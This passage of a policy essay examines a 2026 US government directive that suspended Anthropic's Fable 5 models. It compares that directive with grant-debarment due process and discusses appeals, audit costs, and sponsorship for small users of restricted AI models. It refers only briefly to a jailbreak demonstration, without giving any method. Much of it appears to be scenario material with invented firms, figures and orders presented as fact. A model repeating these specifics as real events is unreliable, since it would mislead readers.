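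Several critics accept much of this. De Mooy considers security review before release reasonable in principle. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, allows in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that another administration might have acted against Mythos as well. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), written on the evening its models went offline, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. These critics dispute the evidence for the June directive and the way the government has used its power since.

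### What critics object to

The government's letter to Anthropic didn't explain its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak for Fable 5, and it reviewed a demonstration. The technique had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risk that other public models didn't share. Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* reports that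 at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics also wrote to the administration to express concern.

These experts could judge only the evidence they had seen, and officials may have known something worse. But when the models went offline, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. If the government had misunderstood the jailbreak, the company had little it could use to show that.

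Secrecy also makes political favouritism hard to rule out. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly grants the Republican National Committee early access before an election but refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. Some people suspected that the June directive was a punishment, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of AI.

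OpenAI had to limit a release two weeks later, which counts against the simplest version of that theory. But the two companies got very different treatment. OpenAI negotiated a 13-day preview, while Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw models it had already released. The difference could reflect the models, the timing or the politics, and without written criteria an outsider can't tell which.

Large companies may also gain an advantage. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, argued that sharing the framework with only the biggest developers could entrench them. Companies that have read the rules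 can plan their next models around them, while smaller rivals have to guess. The disadvantage for open-weight developers is smaller than the letter suggests as long as the framework exempts them, but they can't prepare for an extension they haven't seen.

Customers also compete with one another, and a bank with early access can repair its systems weeks before a rival does. The executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get better defensive tools, but a group of 20 could have included only a few of them.

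The June directive also shut out users whom no audit could have helped. It treated citizens of close allies the same as citizens of hostile states, and all of Legion's developers except Rothrock work in Canada. A nationality rule, like the demand that G42 become an American company, sets a condition that a user can't meet by behaving well.

### Testing the decisions against grant rules

De Mooy asks for public thresholds, a maximum length for each review, written reasons, an appeal to a different authority and regular public reports. If the reports stopped, the arrangement could expire unless Congress renewed it. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to court review and possibly an override by Congress.

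US grant law is a useful comparison because it also lets officials act before they know everything. An agency that attaches conditions to a grant must explain them and say how they can be removed. Debarment, which bars a person or organisation from federal awards, places stricter requirements on the agency. Under Part 180 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency must give its reasons, and the recipient has 30 days to contest them. If the two sides genuinely dispute an important fact, the agency normally has to hold a fact-finding hearing. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years.

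In an urgent case, the agency can suspend the recipient first and hear its objections afterwards. The suspension lapses after 12 months, or 18 if the Justice Department requests an extension, unless formal proceedings have begun. An agency can therefore have emergency powers and still be required to give reasons, hear objections and observe a time limit.

| Protection | Grant and debarment rules | US practice on AI access in 2026 | OpenAI's Daybreak terms |
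|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes | Classified test for models; no public criteria for partners | General factors, but no standard |
| Written reasons | Yes | The June letter gave no specific details | OpenAI acts at its sole discretion |
| Appeal | 30 days to contest, with a hearing on disputed facts | None for customers in the June directive | A new application, which OpenAI may refuse |
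| End date | Yes | None in the June directive | None; access doesn't return automatically |

OpenAI's terms protect a wrongly refused user little better than the government's practice does, but it is reasonable to expect less of a company because a customer who dislikes its terms can try Anthropic or Google. Someone who specifically needed Fable 5 could not get around the June directive by changing supplier. This reason for expecting less of companies weakens as a few developers gain more control over the strongest models, especially if they all consult the same government list.

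Publishing thresholds wouldn't require the government to reveal its tests. De Mooy notes that export rules have long included public figures, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a chip, while the methods of assessment stayed secret. The government could likewise announce that a trusted partner must run critical infrastructure, use hardware keys and have no unreported incidents, without naming any partners. But simple public thresholds encourage evasion. A developer can stay below a limit on training compute and then make the model more capable through further training that uses little compute, so De Mooy would use such a limit only to decide which models need a closer look.

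De Mooy would also let a developer release its model if the government missed its deadline. That makes sense for a release that is otherwise legal, but it would be dangerous to promote users to a higher access level by the same rule. Suppose a provider receives 500 applications for its top access level and reviews 400 in time. Automatic approval would promote 100 unreviewed users, and an attacker would learn to apply in the busiest month. A provider that missed the deadline could instead send the application to a second reviewer and let the user keep its current access in the meantime.

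If the directive had expired every seven days unless the government renewed it with written reasons, officials would have had to justify it on 19 June and again on 26 June. They might have done so easily, but if they had not renewed it, Legion would have regained its model up to 11 days sooner.

### How much would an appeal help?

In the earlier example of a misuse detector, a provider demoted 8 malicious users and 10 innocent ones even after a human had checked the flags. Suppose all 18 appeal, and a second reviewer clears 9 of the 10 innocent users but also mistakenly clears 1 of the 8 malicious ones. The appeals cut the number of wrongly demoted users from 10 to 1, but they also restore one malicious user's access.

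That trade is probably a good one for a model that helps with routine security testing, but not for one that could help someone make a dangerous virus. The provider could reduce the risk of restoring access by putting users who win an appeal on probation for three months, with closer monitoring and a lower usage limit.

A second review needs a new reviewer or new evidence, because the same employee rereading the same log will probably repeat the original mistake. The user may have the missing evidence, such as a client's permission for a test, but can supply it only if the provider explains what looked wrong. However, an attacker might learn from a full explanation how the detector works. For a similar problem, De Mooy would let the government redact only what national security requires. A provider could give the user a summary and show the complete evidence to an outside reviewer bound to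 secrecy.

These considerations favour dividing the power. The developer has the logs, so it is best placed to stop a suspicious session or impose a hold at once. An independent body, which has no sales to protect, could set the criteria and hear appeals. The government could keep an emergency power to suspend a model or a user, with a fixed end date and review by a court. This division would require legislation, because without legal powers the independent body couldn't make a developer hand over its logs or restore a customer's access.

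### Who can afford a good record?

Even a fair appeal does little for a user who never had the chance to build an audit record. The cost of audits can deny small companies that chance, because much of it is the same whatever the customer's size. A $20,000 yearly audit would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million, but 4% for one that takes in $500,000.

Small users also produce less evidence. Kestrel Lane's clean audit of 200 sessions ruled out a rate of missing permissions above about 1.5%. A researcher who runs only 40 sessions a year, all with permission, can rule out only a rate above about 7%, and would need five years of perfect conduct to match the firm's result. A provider that sets one statistical standard for everybody would therefore hold back its smallest users because they run few sessions. It could instead consider how many sessions might lack permission,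 which is up to about 3 a year for the researcher (7% of 40) and up to 300 for Kestrel Lane (1.5% of 20,000).

Some independent researchers study the safeguards of the company that decides on their access. An honest attempt to break a safeguard looks like misuse in a log, and the company may also dislike what the researchers publish. De Mooy expects that, under the present system, researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for a place among the approved organisations.

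Even the risk of an unexplained refusal hurts a small company more than a large one, which can pay for backups and carry on. After June, Rothrock considered moving some of his few engineers from product development to building backups, using several suppliers and models run on the firm's own hardware. He couldn't tell whether this was prudent or a waste of money without knowing what might trigger another suspension. A small company that switches to an open-weight model to be safe also stops building a record with any provider.

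Users in countries without an audit industry may have to hire a foreign auditor at foreign prices, because a provider in California has no reason to trust a local firm it has never heard of. These users will have sparse records for reasons unrelated to their conduct. RUSI expects restrictions on closed models to push developing countries towards open-weight ones, many of them Chinese, which would leave their users with even fewer records to show an American provider later.

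### Paying for audits and vouching for newcomers

A common audit fund like the one in Gujarat could spread the cost. Suppose a provider has 100 large customers and 900 small ones, and each audit costs $20,000, or $20 million in all. If the small customers pay $2,000 each, they contribute $1.8 million, and the large ones pay $182,000 each. For a company with $100 million in revenue, that is under 0.2%. But the large customers could leave for a provider that doesn't charge them for other people's audits, so the fund would need to cover the whole industry or receive public money. Under Executive Order 14409, the budget office must look for grants that could support developers of AI tools for finding software flaws, but the order doesn't mention paying for users' audits.

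Providers could also accept one another's audits, so that a small customer would pay for an audit only once. UN agencies share their assessments of a common partner in a similar way.

Sponsorship suits people who have no record but belong to an institution that does. A university could vouch for a new researcher, supervise the work and answer the provider's questions. The sponsor needs something to lose, or it will vouch for anyone. If a university sponsors 50 researchers and one of them misuses a model, demoting all 50 would punish 49 people for a colleague's act. A one-year suspension of the university's right to sponsor newcomers would give it a reason to choose carefully without stopping anyone's current work.

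However, a university with a large research contract from an AI developer may be reluctant to sponsor that developer's critics, and many independent researchers have no institution at all. Researchers without a sponsor would still need a way to apply directly, even if that route started at a lower level of access and took longer.

The random rechecks in Gujarat suggest a way to make local auditors credible in countries that have few of them. A provider, or several together, could hire auditors in Malawi or Bolivia at local rates and send an experienced firm to recheck one audit in five. The auditors would build records too, and those whose results held up could take on customers at higher access levels.
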